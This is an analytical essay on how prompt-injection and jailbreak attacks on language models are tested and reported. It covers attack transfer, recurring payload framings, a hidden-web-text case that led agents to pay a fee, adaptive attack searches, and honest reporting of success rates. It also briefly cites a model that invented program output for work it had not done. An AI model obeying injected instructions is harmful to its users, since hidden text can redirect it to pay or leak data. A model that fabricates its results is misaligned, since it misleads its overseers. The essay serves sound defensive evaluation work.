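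The competition may also have inflated transfer rates, as the organisers acknowledge, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. A participant whose payload worked on an easy model would naturally try it on harder ones, so the attacks that broke Opus may already have worked on several other models. The organisers removed duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so the same text could enter the pool as an attack on both Gemini and Opus. Replaying the Opus copy on Gemini would then repeat the participant's earlier success there.

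The asymmetry can arise without such reuse, however. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had one language model write and revise jailbreaks for another. Of the jailbreaks written for GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, a much weaker open model, while 27% of those written for Vicuna worked on GPT-4. No competitors were moving favourite payloads from one model to the next, although the same language model wrote both sets.

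Another possible explanation is the choice of scenarios. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, so the 44 attacks that worked on it come from those and perhaps from some of the four pilot scenarios. The Qwen attacks probably cover many more. If the scenarios in which Opus failed are easy for any attacker, the Opus attacks would do well on other models because of the scenarios. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which participants broke both Opus and Qwen.

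The small number of Opus attacks is a weaker objection, at least if the attacks are independent, because even with a margin of error of 15 points, their lowest transfer rate (44%) is far above the 1% that Qwen's attacks achieved on Sonnet. But they may not be independent, since a small group of participants produced most of the activity. If four people had written 11 of the Opus attacks each, and results within each person's set had a correlation of 0.5, the 44 attacks would provide only as much information as about seven independent ones. The margin of error would then be more than 35 points, and the range from 44% to 81% would reflect those four people's methods more than attacks on strong models in general.

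Researchers could test the organisers' explanation properly by having separate groups each attack a single model in the same scenarios, without seeing the others' work, and then exchange payloads. If attacks on strong models exploit something deeper, they should still transfer better than equally reliable attacks on weak models.

### "Universal" payloads

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for payloads that work across models and scenarios with only minimal changes, which they call universal attacks. They converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two attacks whose lists were very similar (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction). They then kept the five linked groups that covered at least three scenarios.

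| General kind of framing | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Participants who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Resembles a formal document that replaces the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses layout to make new rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the model a mode of behaviour | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless text before the instruction | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

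The largest group is the best evidence in the competition that near-copies of one payload can work widely. Its 63 attacks cover 21 of the 41 scenarios, and such a template can save an attacker a lot of work. But 21 scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, so the attacks cover at most a third of them. The group contains only successes, so it can't show how often the same template failed.

The organisers sorted all attempts by type of framing, which gives some idea of how often attempts failed. Of the 9,263 attempts that presented the situation as a simulation, a game or fiction, 3.7% succeeded, only slightly above the 3.2% for the competition as a whole. This type is broader than the group in the table, however, and the successful template may have done much better than the rest.

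"Universal" is also too strong a word for the other four groups, which contain between 6 and 19 attacks each. The linking method can group two attacks that are not very similar if a third resembles both. One participant wrote all the attacks in each of the first four groups, so the number of scenarios partly reflects how persistently that person reused a favourite attack. The fifth group came from nine people and is better evidence that different attackers arrive at the same idea, although they may have read about it in the same place.

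The groups therefore support a claim between the first two, that a nearly fixed framing, fitted with a new injected goal each time, can succeed on several models. Evidence for the broader second claim is mixed. Fabricated reasoning, written to look like the model's own, was among the three most successful types of framing on OpenAI's models, on the Claude models and on the open models. But success rates varied more by model, from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models, than by type of framing, from 1.6% to 4.3% across the 27 types.

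### Two live sites and 26 models

The Arena's participants wrote payloads for models they could test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes payloads the company found on live websites. The people who wrote those payloads could not know which agents would visit. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), dates the case to 3 July 2026.

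The first site imitated the documentation for a software library. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, told it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment with no real money. Four models paid the fee: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

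The second site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text claimed that it was the official address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they would trust. None accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted it when shown other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown nothing else. Zscaler reports this as two models out of 26, but the two failed under different conditions.

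This tests the first claim directly because every model faced the same text. The payment site worked on 15% of the models, including the easiest one to attack in the Arena. The second result fits the Arena less well, because Sonnet 4.5 was one of the hardest models to attack there. Deciding whether a site is genuine is a different task from ignoring an instruction, so a model can be good at only one of them.

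The 22 models that did not pay are not necessarily safe. Zscaler doesn't state how many tries each model got, and a model that pays 10% of the time would have a 90% chance of passing a single try. The test also had no control. The site showed its fee to human visitors as well, so an ordinary false claim about a licence may have been enough to make an agent pay without the hidden text. Running the agent on a copy of the site without that text would show how many of the four payments were due to the injection.

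There is no good evidence that an agent outside the test paid. The OECD entry mentions financial losses, but in a summary labeled AI-generated. SC Media reports that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, though none for the small amount the site requested. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media that the low price may be meant to stay within agents' spending limits. Zscaler's own agent had no such limit, so the experiment did not test this.

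### Small open models as stand-ins

Researchers often develop attacks on small open models because they can run them cheaply, query them as often as they like and inspect their internal calculations. Some then draw conclusions about commercial models they haven't tested, which Evertz and colleagues call the surrogate fallacy. They reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, published at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found the fallacy in more than 20%, including papers where it affected only part of the work. The review also covers topics other than attacks, such as using language models to find bugs, so the figure is not specific to prompt injection.

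Jailbreaks can fail to transfer even between small open models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), jailbreak strings made on Mistral 7B never worked on Google's Gemma models. Whether two models belong to the same family doesn't reliably predict transfer either. The next table, from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), shows how well jailbreaks worked on Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and three versions of the same Llama model with extra training against jailbreaks. The first two methods in the table tailored their attacks to the original Llama model.

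| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70% | 72% | 0%, 7%, 0% |
| AutoDAN | 59% | 97% | 0%, 2%, 0% |
| Inpainting (the paper's own) | 100% | 100% | 98%, 100%, 88% |

The GCG strings worked as well on another company's model as on the one they were made for, but almost always failed on copies of the original model that had been hardened with safety training. In this experiment, a model's safety training mattered more than which model it was derived from. A small open model with little safety training is therefore a poor stand-in for a commercial model with a lot of it.

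An attack's success rate on a smaller model may not predict its success rate on a larger model from the same company. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that exploit an agent's long-term memory. Its researchers tuned payloads on GPT-5 Mini and replayed them unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 85% to 0% with one kind of memory, and from 80% to 70% and from 60% to 35% with two others. These drops differ too much for a single correction to convert GPT-5 Mini's results into GPT-5's. The researchers suspect that payloads transferred worst where their format had to be most exact, and expect that payloads tuned on GPT-5 would do better.

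Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on commercial ones. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that jailbreaks made on an open model transferred widely, with the lowest rate, 52.4%, on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Arena, a researcher who had only Qwen's attacks would have been right to warn users of several other models, but not users of Opus. It is a mistake to claim that a payload does or doesn't transfer without testing it on the second model.

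### The attack that faded on GPT-4

The best-known case of transfer from open to commercial models is the jailbreak in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), which introduced the string-search method GCG. Strings made on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about a third of the time. About two months later, *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposed a defence, reported an attempt to repeat this, with a much lower success rate on GPT-4. Tests with newer snapshots gave similarly low rates.

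| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, request without a string | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Original, string made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| *SmoothLLM*, about two months later | 28.7% | 5.6% |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues, newer snapshots | 57% | 4% |
| Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, newer snapshots | 47% | 4% |

According to *SmoothLLM*, the most plausible explanation is that OpenAI had patched GPT-4 against these strings. The 5.6% is below the original rate for requests with no string, so the strings may have stopped having any effect.

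But the researchers generated new strings with the original software instead of rerunning the same payloads, and they ran a single trial, whereas the original figure was the better of two strings. Success rates for GCG vary greatly even on Llama 2 7B, which no vendor can patch because anybody can keep its files. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published rates for that model of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. *JailbreakBench* attributes its low rates for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

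Differences in method would probably have lowered the GPT-3.5 results too, but those fell only slightly in the first repeat and were higher in the later tests, so the cause is more likely something specific to GPT-4. It could have been a patch aimed at these strings or a newer snapshot with better general safety training. Nobody reran the original strings on the March 2023 snapshot used in the original test.

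In *JailbreakBench*, a popular handwritten jailbreak worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna and for none on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. But OpenAI does not control Llama 2, so a 0% success rate is weak evidence that a developer blocked a particular jailbreak.

GCG-style attacks kept working after older strings became less effective. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (October 2024) described a model trained to generate new strings of this kind. They worked on GPT-4 for 12% of requests, and for 22% with a short phrase added, compared with 6% for strings from the model's predecessor. GPT-4o was about as vulnerable as GPT-4. Tests that used only old strings would have missed this vulnerability.

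## Adapting an attack to each model

When the newsletter payload fails on a new model, its writer can revise it and try again. A tester who stops at the first failure has learned only that one text doesn't work. The model's users want to know whether anybody could write a newsletter that hijacks their assistant. Testing that requires an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the system behaves, rather than a static attack, whose payload is fixed before the test begins.

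### What a failed payload shows

Let p(x) be the chance that payload x works on a given model, and let X be all the payloads that an attacker could write under the threat model. The risk from a determined attacker is the largest p(x) in X. A static test measures p for a single payload, x₀, and

p(x₀) ≤ max p(x), with the maximum taken over X.

The model is vulnerable if x₀ usually works, but if x₀ never works, the maximum success rate could still be anything from zero to 100%. Running x₀ another thousand times gives a more precise estimate of p(x₀) but almost no information about payloads nobody has tried. An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because no search covers all of X, but that bound is usually much closer.

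Old payloads are a particularly poor test of a model's robustness because developers may have trained the model on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that existing training-based defences build their examples from a few handwritten templates. A model trained this way can learn to recognise the templates but still obey the same request when it is worded differently.

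Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested 56 handwritten attack templates on web browser agents. None succeeded in 140 multi-step attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate was 2.6%. On a coding benchmark, though, other handwritten attacks succeeded against the same two models up to 100% of the time. The 2.6% bound accounts for chance variation in the 140 attempts, but it doesn't apply to other payloads or kinds of work.

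Static tests can also make a weaker defence look as strong as a better one. In *PIPETTE* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared their training method, also called PIPETTE, with an earlier one, SecOPD, on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed payloads succeeded about 0.5% of the time against either method. The researchers then ran an automated search that revised its payloads for up to 248 tries on each of 40 test cases. It succeeded in 12 cases against SecOPD and two against PIPETTE.

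### Feedback, revision, a budget and held-out tasks

An adaptive test must specify what the attacker learns from a failed attempt. A real attacker who hides an injection in a newsletter might learn nothing, or only that somebody clicked a link. In the PIPETTE experiments, the attacking program could see every tool call the agent made and everything the tools returned. More feedback makes it easier to find an injection that works, so a test that provides a full record simulates a stronger attacker than most who would use a newsletter.

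The attacker then revises the payload while keeping the goal, model and success criterion the same. A person or another language model can do this. A budget limits the number of tries, time or money. Without a budget, the success rate has no clear meaning, because a longer search can only raise it.

Held-out tasks are cases the attacker doesn't see while developing the payload. For example, the tester might let the attacker practise on 20 inboxes, then freeze the payload and score it on 20 others. If it works only on the first 20, it probably depends on particular emails in them.

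Some tests have no held-out tasks because the attacker starts a new search for every case, and the result is the share of cases broken within the search budget. This design suits an attacker who can practise on a close copy of the victim's inbox, while held-out tasks suit one who must finish a newsletter containing the attack before knowing who will read it. A search that stops at its first success also tends to select payloads that worked by chance, so the tester should rerun successful payloads to check that they work reliably.

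He and colleagues point out that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning papers have used it for attackers who know how the defence works, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine a payload by interacting with the target. An attack can be adaptive in only one sense. The PIPETTE paper's threat model assumes the attacker knows the defence, but the paper's automated searches used their standard instructions, with nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who used knowledge of the defence might do better.

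### From 11% to 81%, and newer results

The test that CAISI published in January 2025 used the held-out design. CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace setting and scored them on the remaining ones. The new attacks raised the success rate on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. They also succeeded in the Slack, travel and banking settings. CAISI concluded that real attackers may not need detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking.

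The staff held out user tasks but not injected goals, so the 81% may not apply to a goal the attackers hadn't worked on. CAISI's account also omits the number of hours or attempts, which makes the result hard to compare with a test of another model.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI used a stricter version of this design for an automated attacker, holding out entire scenarios and whole classes of previously successful attacks. In another test, the attacker worked through ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, choosing which to attack and carrying lessons from one to the next. Real attackers also learn this way, but the learning means the ten outcomes are not independent.

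The more recent *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests injections in web content. It reports separate attacks on seven models using 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 tries per task. The first try used the original payload, and the search stopped when a program confirmed success. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Original payload | Adapted, goal is a false answer | Adapted, goal changes something in the application | Adapted, all goals |
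|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |

With the original payloads, GPT-5.5 appears to be the safest of the four models, and Sonnet 5 appears about four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5. After the attack is adapted to each model, GPT-5.5 is more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5.

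Some of the increase may come from repetition, since the first column allows one try and the others up to 64. For GPT-5.5, sending the original payload 64 times should break at most about 27% of the tasks, or 47% if the true rate were twice the measured one. Revision must therefore account for a substantial part of the 65%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 73%, so repetition alone could have produced the 31%. To separate the two effects, a tester would also have to send the unchanged payload 64 times.

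The searches broke 284 of the tasks on all seven models. On Sonnet 5, the hardest model to attack, they broke about 314, so roughly 90% of those also failed on every other model. If each model's weak tasks were unrelated to the others', that share would be about 40% at most. The searches ran separately for each model, so some tasks are probably easier to attack than others, whatever payload the attacker finds.

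Published defences have also done badly under adaptive testing. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences in October 2025, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### Which changes keep the original claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a single email can make a certain assistant forward a security code to a stranger. Another team can't get the published payload to work, so it changes the attack's goal to reordering the summary and adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to do what emails ask. The new attack succeeds every time, but it provides no evidence about whether an email can make the assistant forward a security code.

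Most claims of vulnerability have the same structure. There is some payload x, allowed by the threat model, for which

Pr[s(R, g) = 1] ≥ τ,

where R is the response of a particular system to x, g is the goal, s is the success criterion and τ is the success rate claimed. The payload is the only part the claim leaves open. A second team can therefore reword the framing as much as it likes and still test the same claim. If it changes anything else, it is testing another one.

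| Change | What a success then shows |
|---|---|
| Reword the payload for the same goal, model and threat model | The original claim holds |
| Replace the goal with a harmless one | The model obeys an outsider when it has no other reason to refuse |
| Use a weaker model | The weaker model is vulnerable |
| Use a more permissive system prompt | An application set up in that way is vulnerable |
| Allow more tries | An attacker with more chances succeeds |
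| Use a looser judge | A milder outcome occurs |

Each of the last five can be good research if the team describes it correctly. For instance, the harmless goal is half of the two-by-two test for separating refusals of harmful goals from resistance to outsiders. A team that has to loosen the system prompt should also report its results under the original one. Saban ran his browser tests with four system-prompt configurations and concluded that the resistance came from the model itself.

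Rewording a payload changes the claim being tested if that claim was about the wording. If a paper reports that one exact payload works on ten models, or that one type of framing is especially effective, a payload with a different framing can't confirm either result. A revision can also change the attack's goal by accident. If the new text asks the assistant to forward the code but no longer specifies an outside address, the assistant might send it to a colleague. Scoring both versions with the same program would catch this.

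A user study from February 2026 used GPT-4o because the study's attacks worked on that model 98.9% of the time. This is a sound choice for an experiment on people, since the researchers want every participant to see a hijacked agent. If the attacks worked 10% of the time, they would need about ten participants to get one who saw it. But because the model was selected for its high rate, that rate is not an estimate of how vulnerable models are in general. It is also a poor estimate for GPT-4o under other attacks, since the industrial-paperwork payloads of Watson and colleagues worked on that model 55.8% of the time. Saban finds a similar bias in recent papers on attacks against computer-using agents, where headline rates of 42% to 98% mostly come from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each paper.

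### Static results on 420 cases, adaptive results on 40

Adaptive tests require many runs of the agent. In the PIPETTE experiments, two searches could use up to 498 tries per case between them. Running both on 420 AgentDojo cases would have taken up to 209,160 runs for every combination of model and defence. On 40 cases, the maximum is 19,920.

In their June 2026 paper, He and colleagues also saved effort by testing adaptive attacks on fewer cases, which makes their main comparison hard to interpret. They tested an undefended Qwen3-4B and several defences for it, and recorded the highest success rate of any attack against each. These rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the static figure comes from 420 cases, and the adaptive figure comes from 40 that they had chosen because they were vulnerable. On Llama 3.1 8B, where they chose a new set of 40, the gap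 was 11.5 points.

Both the attacks and the cases changed, and either could raise the success rate. A static attack with a 21.7% success rate succeeds on 91 of the 420 cases. If all 40 chosen cases were among those 91, the same fixed payload would score 100% on them without adaptation. That is an extreme possibility, and adaptation very probably explains part of the gap, but the two averages don't show how much. A fair comparison would test static and adaptive attacks on the same 40 cases.

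In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues are clearer about this. They chose 40 cases in which a static attack had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, ten from each AgentDojo setting, and used the same 40 for every model and defence. They call the result a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate for all 420 cases. This is a reasonable choice when the number of revisions is limited, because hundreds of them would be wasted on a case where the agent never opens the email that contains the payload.

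All 40 cases were chosen on Qwen3-4B, however, so they are known weak points of that model, and another model may have different ones. The selection also favoured cases in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the rates at which agents complete the user's task under attack may not be typical.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed static attack is weak evidence of robustness. A long adaptive search that fails is strong evidence only if it could have found a weakness had one existed.

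In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that trains a model to respond to a document containing an injection as it would to the same document without one. The defence did well against static attacks. On Google's open model Gemma, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed more of its users' tasks under attack than before. The researchers then tried PISmith, a published program that trains a language model to write payloads and rewards it for those that work. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout training.

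Training of this kind compares a group of payloads and reinforces the ones that did better than the group's average. If every payload fails, all the rewards are equal and the attacking model has nothing to learn from. Several hundred payloads can easily fail even when one in 10,000 would work, so these failures don't show that no payload would work. Dhouib and colleagues declined to count these runs as evidence of robustness, limited their claims to static attacks, and called resistance to adaptive attacks an open question.

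They could have reported the zeros as a success, and many readers would have believed them. Still, a failed search is worth something. Suppose a tester thinks it 80% likely that a defence has a serious weakness, and the search would find such a weakness with probability d. After the search fails, the probability that the weakness exists is

0.8(1 − d) / [0.8(1 − d) + 0.2].

The probability falls to about 29% if d is 90%, but only to 78% if d is 10%, in which case the tester has learned very little from the search.

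Running the same search on a model with known weaknesses gives some idea of d. The undefended models in the PIPETTE experiments show how much d can vary.

| Undefended model | Cases broken by TAP (up to 250 tries each) | Cases broken by genetic search (up to 248 tries each) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

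TAP concentrates on its most promising payloads and drops the rest early, while the genetic search keeps a more varied set. With almost the same number of tries, the genetic search succeeded in nearly twice as many cases on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. If a paper tested its own defence with TAP and a rival's with the genetic search, the comparison could be very unfair even with equal numbers of tries. The same problem arises with human testers, because a team that has spent months on one company's models will probably attack them more effectively than an unfamiliar model.

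The Llama result is more concerning, because TAP alone would have made this undefended model look fairly robust. TAP broke 7.5% of its 40 cases, while a fixed payload that relied on forged message markers succeeded in a single try on 30.5% of the full 420. The rates are not strictly comparable, since the two sets of cases differ and the 40 were chosen for Qwen3-4B's weaknesses. Still, an adaptive test should include the best static attacks as well.

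Low attack success rates on Llama may also reflect limited ability, since it completed only 40% of its ordinary tasks when it wasn't under attack. A search for a successful attack can also fail because of the attacking model. In a study by He and colleagues, safety-trained models often declined to write injections, and when that happens the test measures the attacking model's refusals.

PIPETTE's evidence is strongest on GPT-OSS-20B, where the genetic search broke 37 cases before the training and four afterwards. These results show that the search worked and that the training made it harder. On Llama, the search broke seven cases before the training and one afterwards, which is much weaker evidence. The attacking model had only four billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger budget might break more cases.

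### Thousands of payloads, few attacks

A report that an agent withstood 5,000 payloads, or that a red team found 5,000 working attacks, may be less impressive than it sounds, because 4,900 of the 5,000 might have been rewordings of one idea.

He and colleagues examined this by using attacks as training data. They ran PISmith and another automated attacker, RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working payloads, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They trained copies of the model to resist each collection, then tested them with three attacks not used in the training. They repeated this with a second model and a second training method, and added a collection from their own attacker. The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, broken by whichever of the three attacks did best.

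| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's payloads | Trained on PISmith's payloads | Trained on PIPETTE's payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good responses | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying good responses | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger PISmith collection produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four rows. This is weak evidence that the extra payloads did harm, because the two models differ by only one or two cases in three rows, and even the difference of 19 against 11 in the remaining row could be chance. It is safer to conclude only that two thirds more payloads brought Qwen3-4B no visible benefit.

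The researchers think the attackers kept reusing a few strategies. Rewarding an attacker for every success does little to encourage it to look for a second strategy once it has found one that works. Both programs include a measure to encourage variety, but these measures respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied their measure by changing capitalization and phrasing or by adding irrelevant text.

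PIPETTE's attacker tries to count strategies instead. A language model first describes how each successful payload redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, a vector, and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all of them. If the columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D the basic strategies and Γ the amounts of each strategy in each description, it minimises

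½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term penalises descriptions that the strategies reproduce badly. The second, weighted by α, keeps the number of strategies used for each description small. Another language model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new payload, and the researchers rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1. A reworded payload should score near 1, and one that uses a new strategy should score near 0. PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for payloads that work and score low.

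The same score roughly measures how wide a range of attacks a collection covers. On Qwen3-4B, the strategies in RL-Hammer's collection explained a set of unseen attacks with an average score that levelled off at about 0.20, however long the program ran. PISmith's average stagnated or fell after an early stage. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60, and training on its payloads left the fewest broken cases in every row of the table.

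PIPETTE also collected the most payloads, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. But that is 16% more than PISmith collected, and the difference seems unlikely to explain a drop from 19 broken cases to eight. The researchers haven't checked the rating model against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the differences.

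A tester can also summarise a collection by its effective number of strategies,

1 / Σ qᵢ²,

where qᵢ is the share of payloads that use strategy i. If 900 of 1,000 payloads use one strategy and ten others have ten payloads each, the collection contains 11 strategies but its effective number is only 1.2. The result depends on how finely the tester divides the strategies. PIPETTE uses 32, after its designers also considered 16 and 64, whereas the Arena's organisers sorted framings into 27 types. The tester should therefore fix the categories before counting.

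Revising payloads doesn't solve this problem by itself. *AutoPI* points out that a test that omits a technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it includes. The June paper by He and colleagues has an example from the defender's side. After Qwen3-4B was trained on RL-Hammer's payloads, which were concentrated on two templates, the average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the success rate of one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a genetic search still broke 40% of the vulnerable cases.

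## Reporting success rates honestly

Researchers who report an attack should state what they tried, on which system, how many times, and what failed. Most readers can't find this out any other way. By the time an article about the newsletter payload appears, the vendor may have replaced the model, and even if the old snapshot still exists, few readers will pay for several hundred new tries. But some will use the published rate to decide which model to buy, or whether to let an assistant read their email.

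Kaur points out that a success rate depends on the test as well as the model. If a report doesn't explain how the test worked, many readers will assume that the rate describes today's leading models in ordinary use.

### Four kinds of misreporting

Fabrication means reporting a result that no test produced, such as trying the newsletter payload on two assistants and making up a success rate for a third. An estimate isn't fabricated if the writer explains where it came from. Wang calculated the 97.6% in *AttackEval* with a formula the paper gives, but a journalist who wrote that the attack "succeeded in 97.6% of tests" would be describing tests nobody ran.

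Some researchers now have AI agents run their experiments, so made-up results can also get into a paper without its author's knowledge. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the developer's tests of the new model, describes some cases during training in which the model invented program output or file contents for work it had not done. A researcher who has an agent carry out 500 attempts should compare a sample of the results with the raw logs.

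Selective reporting means publishing true results chosen because they support the claim. Suppose a payload works 20% of the time, and a researcher runs ten batches of ten tries. The chance that at least one batch has four or more successes is 72%, so a researcher who publishes only the best batch will usually report a rate at least twice the true one. Leaving out a method can also mislead. Hong and colleagues compared 20 jailbreak methods and found that excluding just one could reverse which category of attack looked stronger.

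Overgeneralising means claiming more than the tests support. If hidden instructions in an emailed newsletter hijack one small open model, a researcher who concludes that "AI assistants obey hidden instructions in email" is overgeneralising, even if the test was sound and they reported every attempt.

Omission means leaving out a fact that would change how readers understand a true statement. "The payload never worked in 500 tries" is misleading if a guard deleted the newsletter before the model could read it. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has the same problem. The article relies on a result in which no attacks succeeded across 129 test scenarios, with Anthropic's strongest guards switched on. Without them, 3.7% to 4.3% of attempts succeeded. The article's first sentence limits the claim to Anthropic's own software, but someone who saw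 only the headline would credit the model alone for a result that also depended on the guards.

Fabrication is usually deliberate, but the other three can easily happen in good faith. A team may leave out three models because their results seemed dull, or forget to tell readers that the guards were off.

### Missing model names in 72 papers

The survey by Evertz and colleagues gives some idea of how common these problems are. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 that depended on language models, and narrowed more than 1,000 candidates to 72. Two reviewers independently rated each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. The pitfalls range from test data leaking into a model's training to using a language model's labels without checking them.

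Every paper had at least one pitfall in all or part of its work. The most common was not identifying the model precisely, for example by leaving out the snapshot or, for an open model, the level of quantisation. This affected all of 53 papers (73.6%) and part of another nine, and none of the 62 discussed it. By contrast, papers discussed unchecked labels in nine of the 15 cases where reviewers found or suspected them.

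The claim that every paper had a pitfall is less serious than it sounds, because imprecise model names alone account for 62 of the 72. Only the other ten had to have a different fault to be counted. The 73.6% figure means that another team would have trouble finding out which model to test, not that three quarters of the results are wrong. Snapshots of the same model can differ as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the secret-key game, so if that team got a different result, it could not tell whether the original result was false or the model had changed.

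The surrogate fallacy, a form of overgeneralising, affected 34 of the papers, though in most of them it affected only part of the work or was only a likely problem. Five of the papers discussed it.

The ratings involve some judgement. The reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55 across the nine pitfalls, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Evertz and colleagues call this solid, but it leaves room for dispute about individual papers. They also did not publish which paper had which pitfall, to avoid damaging reputations. That choice is reasonable and they disclose it, but it means readers can't check the ratings of individual papers.

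Only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves, and the survey leaves out preprints and company blogs, where many prompt injections first appear. The 73.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for prompt-injection research as a whole.

For later work, Hong and colleagues provide related evidence, though they did not count the same thing. They collected 272 studies of prompt security up to May 2026 and compared their own experiments with 12 earlier evaluations, two of them from 2026. They report that only four of the 12 kept settings such as temperature and output length at least partly the same for the models under attack, and that none used the same assistant model for every attack that needs one to write or revise its prompts. They chose the criteria and were comparing these papers with their own, so the count may be somewhat unfair to the others. Individual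 papers also use ambiguous model names. For example, the 2026 paper on industrial documents gives two names for its Claude model. Such cases show that the problem persists but not how common it is.

This fault is easier to fix than most of the others because any researcher can record a model's version identifier. Leakage, by contrast, may be impossible to rule out because vendors often keep their training data secret. Evertz and colleagues recommend also reporting the date and method of access and, for open models, the exact version of the files and the level of quantisation.

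### What developers publish about their own models

Developers have more resources than most academic teams, and their system cards are often the only detailed evidence about a new model when it comes out. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by the spring of 2026 and found that no two reported results in the same way. Anthropic reported that browser-based attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963.

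OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.963 for resistance to known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. A higher score is better. Earlier models scored 0.649 (GPT-5.1), 0.971 (GPT-5.2) and 0.998 (GPT-5.4). The section doesn't give the number of attacks, the number of tries or a margin of error, and doesn't comment on the drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

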